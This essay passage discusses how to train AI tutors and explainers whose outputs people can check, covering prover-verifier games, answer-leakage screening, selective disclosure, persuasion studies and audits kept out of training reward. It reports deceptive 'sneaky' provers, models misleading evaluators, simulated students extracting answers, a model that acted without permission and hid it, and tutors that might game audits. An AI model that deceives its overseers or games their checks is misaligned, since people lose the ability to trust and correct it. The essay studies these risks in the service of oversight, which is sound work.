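Developers can also train a model to write explanations that are easy to check, without dictating the format. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions longer, stranger and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

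Their method uses a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which was trained with about a thousandth as much computation in the main experiment. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it gets the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that it rates highly. In the next round, they add the new deceptive solutions to the verifier's training, so the same tricks no longer work.

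For example, one problem says that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it was giving Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, but the prover made a mistake in turning the words into numbers.

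Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as training went on. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the original model, although the helpful prover was much better at maths. A verifier that is hard to fool can therefore lead to explanations that people can check, even though no person's reaction affects the reward.

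The method improved accuracy about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final scores of 60% and 80%, respectively.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computation. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable and produced weak provers. With one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the solutions, while the prover can too easily predict the mistakes of one its own size. They can't rule out that other settings would have worked better.

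The result looks more hopeful than that of Wen and colleagues, whose models learned to mislead human evaluators, but the two experiments used different rewards. Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answer to every problem. When they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifier became harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no more accurately than before, at least in a small study with design flaws. The bridge has no answer key, so developers would have to hope that a habit of writing checkable solutions carries over from other problems, and this experiment covered only one kind of problem.

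Judging a solution is also easier than learning from it. A pupil might see within 45 seconds that every line is right and still be unable to do the next sum.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model to solve the problems and then a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the older method gave its model no room to reason before writing a proof. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

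The translator only has to keep the solver's answer, not its reasons, so it could give a sound argument for the bridge's cables that doesn't reflect how the solver chose them.

### Screening the tutor's messages

A restriction can also apply after the tutor writes its reply. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) describes a system that screens each reply before the student sees it. The platform decides how much the tutor may reveal, from a question about the next step to a full worked answer. A program searches the reply for the solution, numbers that would give it away, and decisive steps. In a stricter mode, a language model also reads the conversation. If either rejects the reply, the student gets a standard message instead.

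Three judge models marked replies to the same 599 prompts, and a reply counted as giving too much away if at least two of them flagged it:

| Tutor | Replies flagged | Helpfulness (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no screening | 181 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict screening | 0 | 1.30 |
| Rule-based hints, no language model | 0 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt, no screening | 19 | 1.90 |

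Strict screening replaced 581 of the 599 replies, so the student almost never saw the tutor's own words. Rule-based hints revealed just as little by this measure and scored slightly higher for helpfulness. Instructing a different model to tutor removed most of the problem with almost no drawback, although changing the model makes that comparison less direct.

In a further test with 480 attempts to extract answers, screening cut the number of flagged conversations from 42 to 8. These counts are probably too low. In a sample rated by three people, at least two of them flagged 32 of 117 conversations without screening and 16 of 119 with it, and the judge models had caught only about a tenth of those. After Kadir adjusted the program that searches for telltale text to handle 200 test cases perfectly, it caught none of the leaks in 200 new ones. He didn't measure whether screening helps students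 learn.

Students put pressure on these limits, because a pupil who wants to finish her homework would often rather have the answer. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, measured how often tutors gave in. They told each tutor not to reveal the answer, then had a simulated student try to get it. One student model only had instructions to do this, while another had been trained for it. The table shows how often the tutor revealed the answer:

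| Tutor | Instructed student | Trained student | Trained student, tutor with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 10% | 34% | 3–6% |
| Qwen-32B | 4% | 70% | 3–4% |
| Qwen-7B | 14% | 82% | 38–61% |

In the defences, either the tutor reasoned before replying or other models checked and rewrote its replies. The rates in the first column are low partly because the instructed student often solved the problem itself instead of pressing for the answer. GPT-5 was much better at withholding answers, though its hints sometimes made the answer too obvious.

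Zhao and colleagues also tested the 2025 tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, which had been trained to avoid giving away answers. It gave the trained student the answer 83% of the time, about as often as the model it was built from, although it took two more turns on average to do so.

### Three results out of ten

Claims that each pass their test can still mislead by omission, like the report that left out the failed wind test. A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are ten test results for the bridge. Five of them each double the odds that it is safe, and the other five each halve the odds. The inspector starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If the explainer shows her three favourable results and she takes them at face value, the odds become

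2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1

and her confidence rises to 8/9, or 89%. If she sees all ten results, the doublings and halvings cancel out, and she stays at 50%.

A fractions tutor can do the same with arithmetic. It could use the shortcut on 1/2 + 1/3, 1/4 + 1/5 and 1/3 + 1/7, get three correct answers and stop there. It never claims that the shortcut always works, but the pupil will probably conclude that it does. *RCMN* (2026), which classifies misleading messages, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports, whether or not its statements are true. This definition covers both cases. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for AI messages that distort while using true facts, draws on research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret them.

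A strict rule against false statements may make explanations worse. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model in which a heavier penalty for literal untruths makes the speaker less biased but the message noisier, so the listener has a less precise belief. It points out that such penalties can punish statements that convey what matters better than a literal description would. The tutor's pizza picture might be such a statement.

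### A sceptical reader

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a reply to the worry about omissions in 1981. If a buyer knows that a seller could prove the quality of his goods, she should assume the worst about whatever he leaves out. He then does better by revealing everything except the very worst, which she can infer from his silence.

Suppose the inspector knows there are ten results and counts any she isn't shown as unfavourable. If the explainer shows her three favourable results, she counts the other seven as unfavourable, and the odds become 2³/2⁷, or 1 to 16.

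| Favourable results shown | Trusting inspector | Sceptical inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 6% |
| 4 | 94% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% |

With a sceptical inspector, the explainer does best by showing all five favourable results. She guesses correctly that the other five are bad and ends up at 50%, exactly as if she had seen everything. So her scepticism can do the work of a rule about completeness, but only under several assumptions:

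| Assumption | Pupil | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer can't fake a result | A calculator would expose it | True if the laboratory confirms each result |
| The reader knows what the explainer could have shown | She doesn't know which sums would expose the shortcut | She doesn't know how many simulations the AI ran |
| The reader knows which conclusion earns the explainer a reward | She may think that a tutor has no reason to mislead her | She can guess that it is approval of the design |
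| Showing more costs nothing | Fifty sums would exhaust her | She has only so many hours to read |
| The reader is suspicious enough to draw the inference | Few ten-year-olds are | Probably |

The inspector's biggest difficulty is that she can't know what else the explainer could have shown. Suppose it shows her three successful tests. Her confidence should be 89% if those are the only tests, but 6% if there were ten and the explainer hid seven failures. If she trusts the explanation, a selective explainer can fool her, but if she assumes the worst, she rejects an honest explainer that has nothing more to show. An AI can also run thousands of simulations and report the ones that turned out well, so there may be no fixed number of tests for her to ask about.

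Having someone other than the explainer keep the list would help. A laboratory could number each wind test before running it, and the format could require the explainer to report every numbered test. Developers could log the AI's simulations in the same way. Neither list would include a test that nobody thought to run. In a debate, an opposing AI could point out a missing test if it knew about it.

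### A new story about old facts

An explanation can mislead people even after full disclosure. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a persuader whose audience already knows all the facts. The persuader offers a new interpretation of those facts, and people adopt it if it fits them better than the one they had.

Suppose the inspector has ten strain readings from a model of the bridge, five high and five low, and worries about the high ones. The explainer points out that all five high readings came on hot days and all five low ones on cool days, and says heat must have distorted the readings. If she had thought each reading was equally likely to be high or low, she would have given this exact pattern a 1 in 1,024 chance. The heat explanation makes the pattern almost certain, so it seems to fit about a thousand times better.

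But the explainer found the story after seeing the readings. If it searched a thousand unrelated details of the log, such as the time of day or who was on duty, it could expect about one to match all ten readings by chance. The heat story might be true, but the ten readings alone can't show whether it is.

Requiring a test for each claim helps here, as long as the test uses new data. The explainer could predict the readings for the next five hot days, and the inspector could compare them with the actual readings.

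### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that making many factual claims can itself persuade people. In a 2025 study led by Kobi Hackenburg, AI systems were most persuasive when told to supply information, and conversations with more fact-checkable claims changed people's minds more. The methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

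In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems, which were told to use information, moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

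The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. People also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

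The researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, so this is good evidence that length and speed matter, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because of the number of claims. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across the 13 groups of conversations in the first two experiments, but longer messages differ in other ways too. When coaching led the debaters to make about 50% more claims, they were not clearly more persuasive.

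The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, at 75%, than the total number of claims did. People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

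The AI systems in these experiments were trying to persuade people rather than teach them, and some of the persuasion may have come from good arguments. But the findings are evidence against relying on free text with the persuasive devices removed. The AI systems already used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such wording didn't reduce their advantage. Deleting the compliments from the bridge report would still leave its forty pages of claims.

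A limit on the number of claims would give the inspector time to check each one, but would also force the explainer to leave things out. If the explainer may report only three of the ten test results, it can pick three favourable ones and raise her confidence to 89%. If the laboratory keeps the list and she picks three test numbers at random, she will see three favourable results only one time in twelve.

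## Can understanding be tested without being rewarded?

Developers can measure what learners understand without rewarding the AI for it. They could train the fractions tutor on a teacher's approval of its messages, test its pupils a month later, and use the marks only to judge whether the tutor teaches well. A test used this way is an **audit measure**, a measurement of understanding that developers use to inspect a system but keep out of its training reward. The tutor's explanations still affect the marks, but the marks don't affect the reward, so the tutor has no control incentive over them.

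The Kenyan charity's own exam and Chicago's retests of suspicious classes were similar checks on human teachers, and both showed much smaller gains than the exams that counted.

### What a reward does to a test

Before anyone trains on a test, pupils who do well on it mostly understand the subject, because understanding it is the usual way to do well. Once the marks are used as a reward, they are weaker evidence of understanding.

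*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an example that also applies to tutors. Suppose 10% of the training methods a company might try would produce an honest tutor. The company has a test that 90% of honest tutors pass and 90% of misleading tutors fail. But a small change would let almost any misleading tutor pass.

If the company penalises tutors during training for failing the test, training will probably make that small change. Nearly every tutor then passes, and the chance that a passing tutor is honest is still about 10%. Suppose the company instead waits until training is over, discards any tutor that fails, and tries another method at random. The two ways of passing are then equally likely:

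honest and passes: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

misleading and passes: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A tutor that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being honest. The company would have to train between five and six tutors, on average, to get one that passes. If it had a second test that was just as accurate and made independent mistakes, a tutor that passed both would be honest 90% of the time.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, by the essay's own account, a guess about how training would go. The assumptions may also be too optimistic. If only 1% of methods produce honest tutors, and honest tutors are only twice as likely to pass, a tutor that passes has about a 2% chance of being honest. According to a comment on the essay, methods may also succeed or fail together, and if they all fail, testing won't find an honest tutor.

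A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should train on some measures and save others for audits, since almost any reward already correlates somewhat with what they want. For a tutor, a check on the arithmetic probably belongs in training, because a program can do it reliably. A delayed test of understanding is more useful as an audit because it is easier to game and harder to replace.

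### Practice and exams

The most convenient measure of learning is how well pupils do while they are using the AI, and it can be badly wrong. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version with safeguards meant to protect learning, and a third had no AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The table compares the first two groups with the third:

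| Group | Practice scores | Exam scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | +127% | About the same |

Pupils got excellent practice scores with both chatbots, but those scores were a poor guide to what they had learned. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse alone. The safeguards in the other chatbot removed most of that harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than pupils who had never used AI.

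The experiment shows why the exam needs a comparison group. The ordinary chatbot's pupils may well have learned something during practice, so testing them only before and after might have made the chatbot look successful. Nobody trained the chatbots on the pupils' scores, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding a chatbot for those scores would do.

The AI being tested can also influence the comparison group. In a trial of Google's LearnLM in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised the AI's messages and also taught sessions without it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) notes that if the tutors reused the AI's ideas in those sessions, the measured difference between the two kinds of tutoring would be smaller than the true difference. It recommends giving each student one kind of support for the whole study, following students for several months, and using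 outside standardised tests.

The delay matters because some gains fade. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. The students took tests without AI immediately afterwards and again a week later. Access to AI raised scores on the first test, and a smaller gain remained on the second. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment randomised access to AI, but if students chose how to use it, some of this difference may reflect the kind of student who uses AI as a tutor.

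New problems help only if the false shortcut fails on them, so the audit needs sums like 2/3 + 1/4. It could also include a question about why 1/2 + 1/3 can't be 2/5. A pupil who understands fractions can answer that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 she started with, a reason she couldn't get from any shortcut for adding.

### Planted errors

The inspector is harder to test, because nobody has an answer key for the new bridge. An auditor can partly get around this by planting a few errors in the explainer's report, such as a changed number in a load calculation, and asking the inspector what is wrong. He knows which claims he changed, so he can mark her answers without knowing whether the bridge will stand.

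He also has to count false alarms. Suppose he alters 4 of 20 claims. If the inspector objects to 3 of those and to 1 of the other 16, she is reading critically. If she objects to 3 of the 4 and 12 of the other 16, she is objecting to three quarters of all the claims and can't tell the altered ones from the rest. He can plant only errors he would recognise himself. If he believes the same wrong fatigue figure as everybody else, he won't learn from this exercise that she has accepted it.

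Planted errors also work with pupils, as long as the exercise comes after the lesson and someone tells them which claims were false, so that they don't learn the errors.

An audit should measure trust separately, because flattery can raise a learner's trust without changing her marks. Asking pupils whether they trust the tutor gives a rough answer. A better test shows a randomly chosen half of the pupils a false claim under the tutor's name and the other half the same claim under a classmate's name. If many more pupils accept it from the tutor, they are relying on the source rather than the reasons. Some extra trust is sensible when a tutor is usually right, so the auditor would mainly watch for a gap that grows while the tutor's accuracy stays the same.

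Developers also need to check how reliably the audit catches misleading tutors. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of problems than if it catches 99%. To measure this, developers could deliberately train some tutors to teach the false shortcut and count how many the test catches. If half of all tutors are misleading and honest ones always pass, a tutor that passes the weaker test has a 29% chance of being misleading, compared with 1% for the stronger test.

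A capable tutor might also notice that it is being audited and teach more carefully. Developers can make this difficult by waiting until the lessons are over and then randomly choosing which pupils to test.

### Trials by AI companies

AI companies have started to run trials with some of these features. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment with over 300 college students preparing for exams. Some used ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems, while others used ordinary online resources with AI overviews switched off. Study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15%, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI's analysis included everyone who was offered study mode, even those who barely used it. This usually makes the effect look smaller,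 but it avoids comparing keen students with reluctant ones.

Google DeepMind ran a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 12 schools over eight weeks. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that students who used Gemini's Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations in maths over the comparison group, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. He also describes this as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The gain sounds much larger in years because typical progress there is slow, at an implied rate of about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

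Teachers designed the lessons and led discussions, so the result is evidence about teachers with Gemini, not about Gemini alone. Students who were already strong at maths gained the most, and an average score would not show this. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable result afterwards.

The University of Tartu is running the most ambitious trial, in Estonia, with Stanford and OpenAI. It will involve roughly 20,000 upper-secondary students over 12 months, according to OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the partners will combine chat logs with standardised tests and track changes in motivation, persistence and how students regulate their own learning.

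Companies replace their models before a year-long trial can finish. OpenAI plans to continue its education research across model releases. *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, quotes the company as saying that some questions "may take years to answer well". By then, the results will describe a tutor that students no longer use. They could still show which ways of teaching last, but they couldn't be used to clear the latest version for release.

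### How results get back into training

Test marks can influence training even when they aren't part of the reward. If a company saves ten versions of its tutor (called checkpoints), tests each one with pupils, and releases the one whose pupils get the best marks, it is selecting for marks even though it never rewarded the tutor for them. The same thing happens when developers try several penalties for handing over answers and keep the one that leads to the best exam results.

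Test results can also affect the reward less obviously, when someone uses them to rewrite the rubric. If pupils fail on 2/3 + 1/4, someone might add a criterion such as "includes a sum where the numerators aren't 1". The next tutor learns to include such a sum, perhaps without explaining it, and later pupils pass that question. Published rankings also favour tutors whose pupils test well, even if a company never tests its own tutor, because schools choose the top-ranked tutors and other developers copy them.

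OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite includes tests of memory and critical thinking, as well as automated graders that score conversations by whether the learner achieved her objective and whether the teaching was sound. OpenAI says it wants to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes", which might mean changing the standing instructions rather than the training reward. The goal is reasonable, but once developers have used these measures to improve a model, they need other measures to find out how much of the improvement is real.

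The effect of choosing among checkpoints is easy to estimate. Suppose ten versions come from the same training method, and their test scores vary around an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average, or 66.2. Now suppose that half the variance comes from real differences in how well pupils understand, and the other half from luck and from tricks such as the shortcut. Then

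expected real gain = 1.54 × (real variance / total variance) = 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77

Only about 3.1 points of the winner's 6.2-point lead over the average reflect better understanding among its pupils. If all ten versions taught equally well, none of the lead would reflect better understanding.

| Versions compared | Gain in measured score | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
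| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Both gains are in standard deviations of the measured score. Selecting a tutor by its audit score still makes the tutor better on average, but the score then overestimates how good the tutor is. Selection is also fairly weak, since comparing a hundred times as many versions only about doubles the gain.

The bell curve may make this look safer than it is. Suppose one version in a hundred uses a trick that adds five standard deviations to its score. If developers compare ten versions, the chance that at least one uses the trick is about 10%, and a version that does will almost certainly score highest. If they compare a hundred, the chance is 63%.

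### Acting on the results

Pupils gain nothing from the test unless developers act on its results. But acting on them turns the test into a weak training signal, so developers can't trust it as much next time. How much less they can trust it depends on how they act, and there are several ways to limit the loss.

Developers could limit how often they see the test results. If they learn only whether each version passed, ten looks can produce at most 1,024 patterns of results. That is far less information than thousands of individual rewards provide, but it can be enough for them to end up choosing a version that passes by a trick. They could also use one test to choose between versions and save another for a single final check, as machine-learning researchers commonly do.

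The final test should use fresh questions, which remove the luck from the winner's score because a version that was lucky once will probably not be lucky again. They don't remove the effect of tricks. In the example with ten versions, suppose luck and tricks each account for half of the false gain. On a fresh test of the same kind, the winner would score about 64.6, still 1.5 points higher than its teaching justifies. Only a different kind of question would expose the gain from tricks. Teachers can easily write new questions about fractions, but an engineer who plants errors in bridge reports will eventually run out of ideas, and developers will learn what he tends to plant.

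A separate team can keep the test questions and scores, so that the people who train the tutor learn only the verdict. OpenAI has begun something like this for safety. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask it to redact confidential information but not findings that are only unfavourable. These terms do more to help assessors report honestly than to keep their tests secret. Apollo will publish its methods, and a developer who reads them can train a model to get past them, even unintentionally. Auditors of a tutor could publish the verdict immediately and the questions only after they stop using them.

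If the fractions tutor fails its audit, the remaining option is for developers to return to a version from before the problem appeared and train again, instead of penalising the failed version until it passes. This is closer to the essay's example, where discarding the tutor and drawing another at random kept the test informative. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it acted without users' permission and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning.

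Retraining is expensive, though, so instead of choosing the next method at random, developers look at why the last tutor failed and change whatever seems responsible. This is sensible and often all they can afford, but the change may fix only the symptom that the test detects and leave the cause in place. The test is therefore safer to use for rejecting a tutor than for deciding how to repair it.

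### Keeping a model's reasoning away from its graders

AI developers already try to protect a model's chain of thought in this way. This is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. If the programs that give rewards could also read it, training might teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning instead of behaving well.

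In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for the safety evidence companies should need before they continue reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one guideline, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that this reasoning is informative because training doesn't punish the model for what it writes there and favours whatever thinking helps it reach a good answer.

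The same dilemma applies here, since developers who find something alarming in the reasoning will change the training. The rule blocks the stronger route, in which the reasoning affects thousands of rewards, but not the weaker one, in which developers act on what they read. A rule that keeps learners' test marks out of a tutor's reward would also block only the stronger route.

A company can break even a clear rule by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded the reasoning of several models during training despite its policy against doing so, including GPT-5.4 mini, which it had already released. It saw no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure and would expect damage if the pressure from grading were strong enough. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT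 during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Learners' test scores could similarly leak into training if a company stores them with the lesson transcripts its graders read.

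## Can an AI teach well if it is not rewarded for the learner's progress?

Most of the methods so far protect the learner by making the reward ignore some or all of what happens to her. There is an obvious argument that this must produce bad teachers:

1. Good teaching adapts to what the learner thinks.
2. Adapting means choosing words for their effect on her mind.
3. A reward that ignores this effect can't train an AI to choose words for it.

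If all three premises are true, developers have to choose between a safe tutor and a good one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor without including the student's results in its reward, and its student improved less, which gives the argument some support. But the first premise is weaker than it sounds, and the other two use the word "effect" in different senses.

### Knowing what she thinks

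Suppose two pupils get 1/2 + 1/3 wrong. One adds the tops and the bottoms and gets 2/5. The other changes only the denominators, writes 1/6 + 1/6 and gets 2/6. Developers tell a judge which mistake the pupil makes, show the judge the tutor's next message, and ask how well it addresses that mistake. The scores might be:

| Tutor's next message | Pupil who adds tops and bottoms | Pupil who changes only denominators |
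|---|---|---|
| "Try 1/2 + 1/2 your way" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Is 1/6 of a pizza as much as 1/2?" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A general lesson on common denominators | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first message works on the first pupil because her method gives 2/4, and she probably knows that two halves make more than a half. It does nothing for the second pupil, who gets that sum right because the denominators already match.

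A tutor that works out which pupil it has can earn 0.9 every time. If the two mistakes are equally common, a tutor that doesn't can average at most 0.55. So this reward trains the tutor to adapt, even though nobody measures what either pupil thinks afterwards. In a diagram, the arrows are

pupil's mind before → tutor's message → judge's score

pupil's mind before → judge's score

tutor's message → pupil's mind after

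The score depends on the learner's mind before the message, which the tutor can't change because it is in the past. Her mind after the message doesn't affect the score, so the tutor has no control incentive over it.

An AI need not be rewarded for the learner's progress to teach well. A good teacher chooses words for the effect she expects them to have, and her expectations come from teaching other pupils. A judge can use the same kind of knowledge to reward an AI's explanation while ignoring its actual effect on this pupil.

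The separation is complete only for a single message. In a longer lesson, the first message affects what the pupil believes before the second. A tutor could plant a mistake that is easy to correct and then earn 0.9 for correcting it. Myopic training removes that incentive. The judge also needs information about the pupil that the tutor can't edit, such as a worksheet she did before the lesson. If the tutor writes the diagnosis, it can report whichever mistake its message happens to address.

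### A judge who knows the student's state

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained a maths tutor with a judge of roughly this kind. Its simulated student has an explicit record of which pieces of knowledge it has mastered and which pieces it needs before it can use others. It also has a profile of traits such as attention and perseverance. At each turn, the simulator uses both to choose the student's behaviour, such as asking for help or drifting off task, and then writes the student's reply.

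After each dialogue, a judge model reads the whole transcript, the problem, a reference solution and information about the student's state. It scores eight qualities: accuracy, withholding the answer, completeness, manageable amounts of information, guiding by questions, prompting reflection, adapting to the student, and emotional support. If the tutoring is incomplete, every score becomes zero. The researchers also scale each quality's scores separately before averaging them, so that a quality with widely varying scores can't dominate training.

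The table shows some of the scores that a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave out of 100:

| Quality | Before training | PEARL | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Withholding the answer | 41.1 | 76.5 | 51.6 | 80.4 |
| Prompting reflection | 37.0 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 57.8 |
| Adapting to the student | 60.9 | 73.5 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
| Average of all eight | 69.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

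The score for adapting to the student rose by 12.6 points, although according to the argument such a reward can't teach this quality. But two general-purpose models scored much higher on it with only an instruction to tutor by asking questions, so a model's general ability may matter more for adaptation than this kind of training does.

The outside evaluator isn't entirely independent either. The judge was trained on labels written by another Gemini model, so the judge and the evaluator may share biases. One of the rival tutors is also a Gemini model. However, experienced teachers who compared anonymous dialogues reached similar conclusions. They preferred the trained tutor to its starting model 66% of the time, counting ties as half, but preferred both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

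PEARL also partly rewards the outcome. The simulator updates the student's state after each of the tutor's messages, and the judge considers these changes. Completeness includes helping the student reach the correct answer, and failing on completeness can reduce the whole reward to zero. So the tutor can still gain by changing the student's mind. To prevent this, developers would have to show the judge only the student's state before each message and reward each message separately.

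The students were all simulated. When human experts compared a simulated reply with a real student's, they identified the real one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chang and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether better scores lead to lasting gains for real students. They also had the advantage of a simulator whose record of what its student knows is correct by construction, whereas in a classroom someone has to estimate what each student knows.

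### How little human tutors know

Human tutors are the natural source of evidence on the first premise. If one-on-one tutoring works because the tutor adapts to what the pupil thinks, good tutors should know what their pupils think.

Tutoring certainly works, though not as well as people once believed. An influential 1984 paper by Benjamin Bloom claimed that it raised results by two standard deviations. In 2011, Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments that compared human tutors with computer ones. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives his average effects:

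| Kind of tutoring | Gain (standard deviations) | A middling student moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 0.79 | 79th percentile |
| Program that responds to each step | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Program that responds only to the final answer | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |

Many researchers had expected tutoring to keep improving as the exchanges between tutor and student got finer. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, argues that the benefit levels off instead. Responding to each step is much better than responding only to the answer, but a human's free conversation adds very little to that. (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems.)

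Human tutors are also bad at telling what their pupils think. In *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (Jeong, Siler and Chi, 1997), biology and nursing students taught 13- and 14-year-olds how blood circulates. Twice during the session, the pupils drew the path of the blood, and the tutors drew what they thought their pupils believed. The tutors noticed 63% of the facts their pupils were missing, but only 7% of the false things their pupils believed. They identified a pupil's overall picture 82% of the time when it was correct, but only 15% of the time when it was wrong. They usually missed a wrong picture because they assumed that the pupil had understood.

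These were novices, and equipment failures left usable data from only 15 pairs. But experience doesn't seem to help much. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) repeated the exercise with 21 biology teachers, who had taught for 13 years on average, and 25 university students. The teachers' pupils averaged 8.1 out of 11 at the end of the session, but the teachers estimated 10.0. The university students overestimated their pupils by about as much. Both groups thought their judgement had improved during the session, although on average it hadn't. The teachers were better at telling when their own judgement was accurate.

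VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* describes experiments that tested whether tutors teach better when told what their pupils believe. Tutoring became more effective when researchers told tutors which correct ideas their pupils were missing. When researchers told them about their pupils' misconceptions, most tutors taught as before and got the same results. Tutors who kept the same student for a long time did no better than tutors who rotated. A tutor who sees an error typically teaches the correct method again, and this seems to be enough for most pupils.

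The two messages about fractions are still relevant, because the tutors in those experiments might not have known how to use a diagnosis, whereas an AI could learn thousands of replies to particular mistakes. But the experiments suggest that a tutor can teach well without an accurate picture of what a pupil believes, by adapting to what she writes, which a judge can also read in the transcript.

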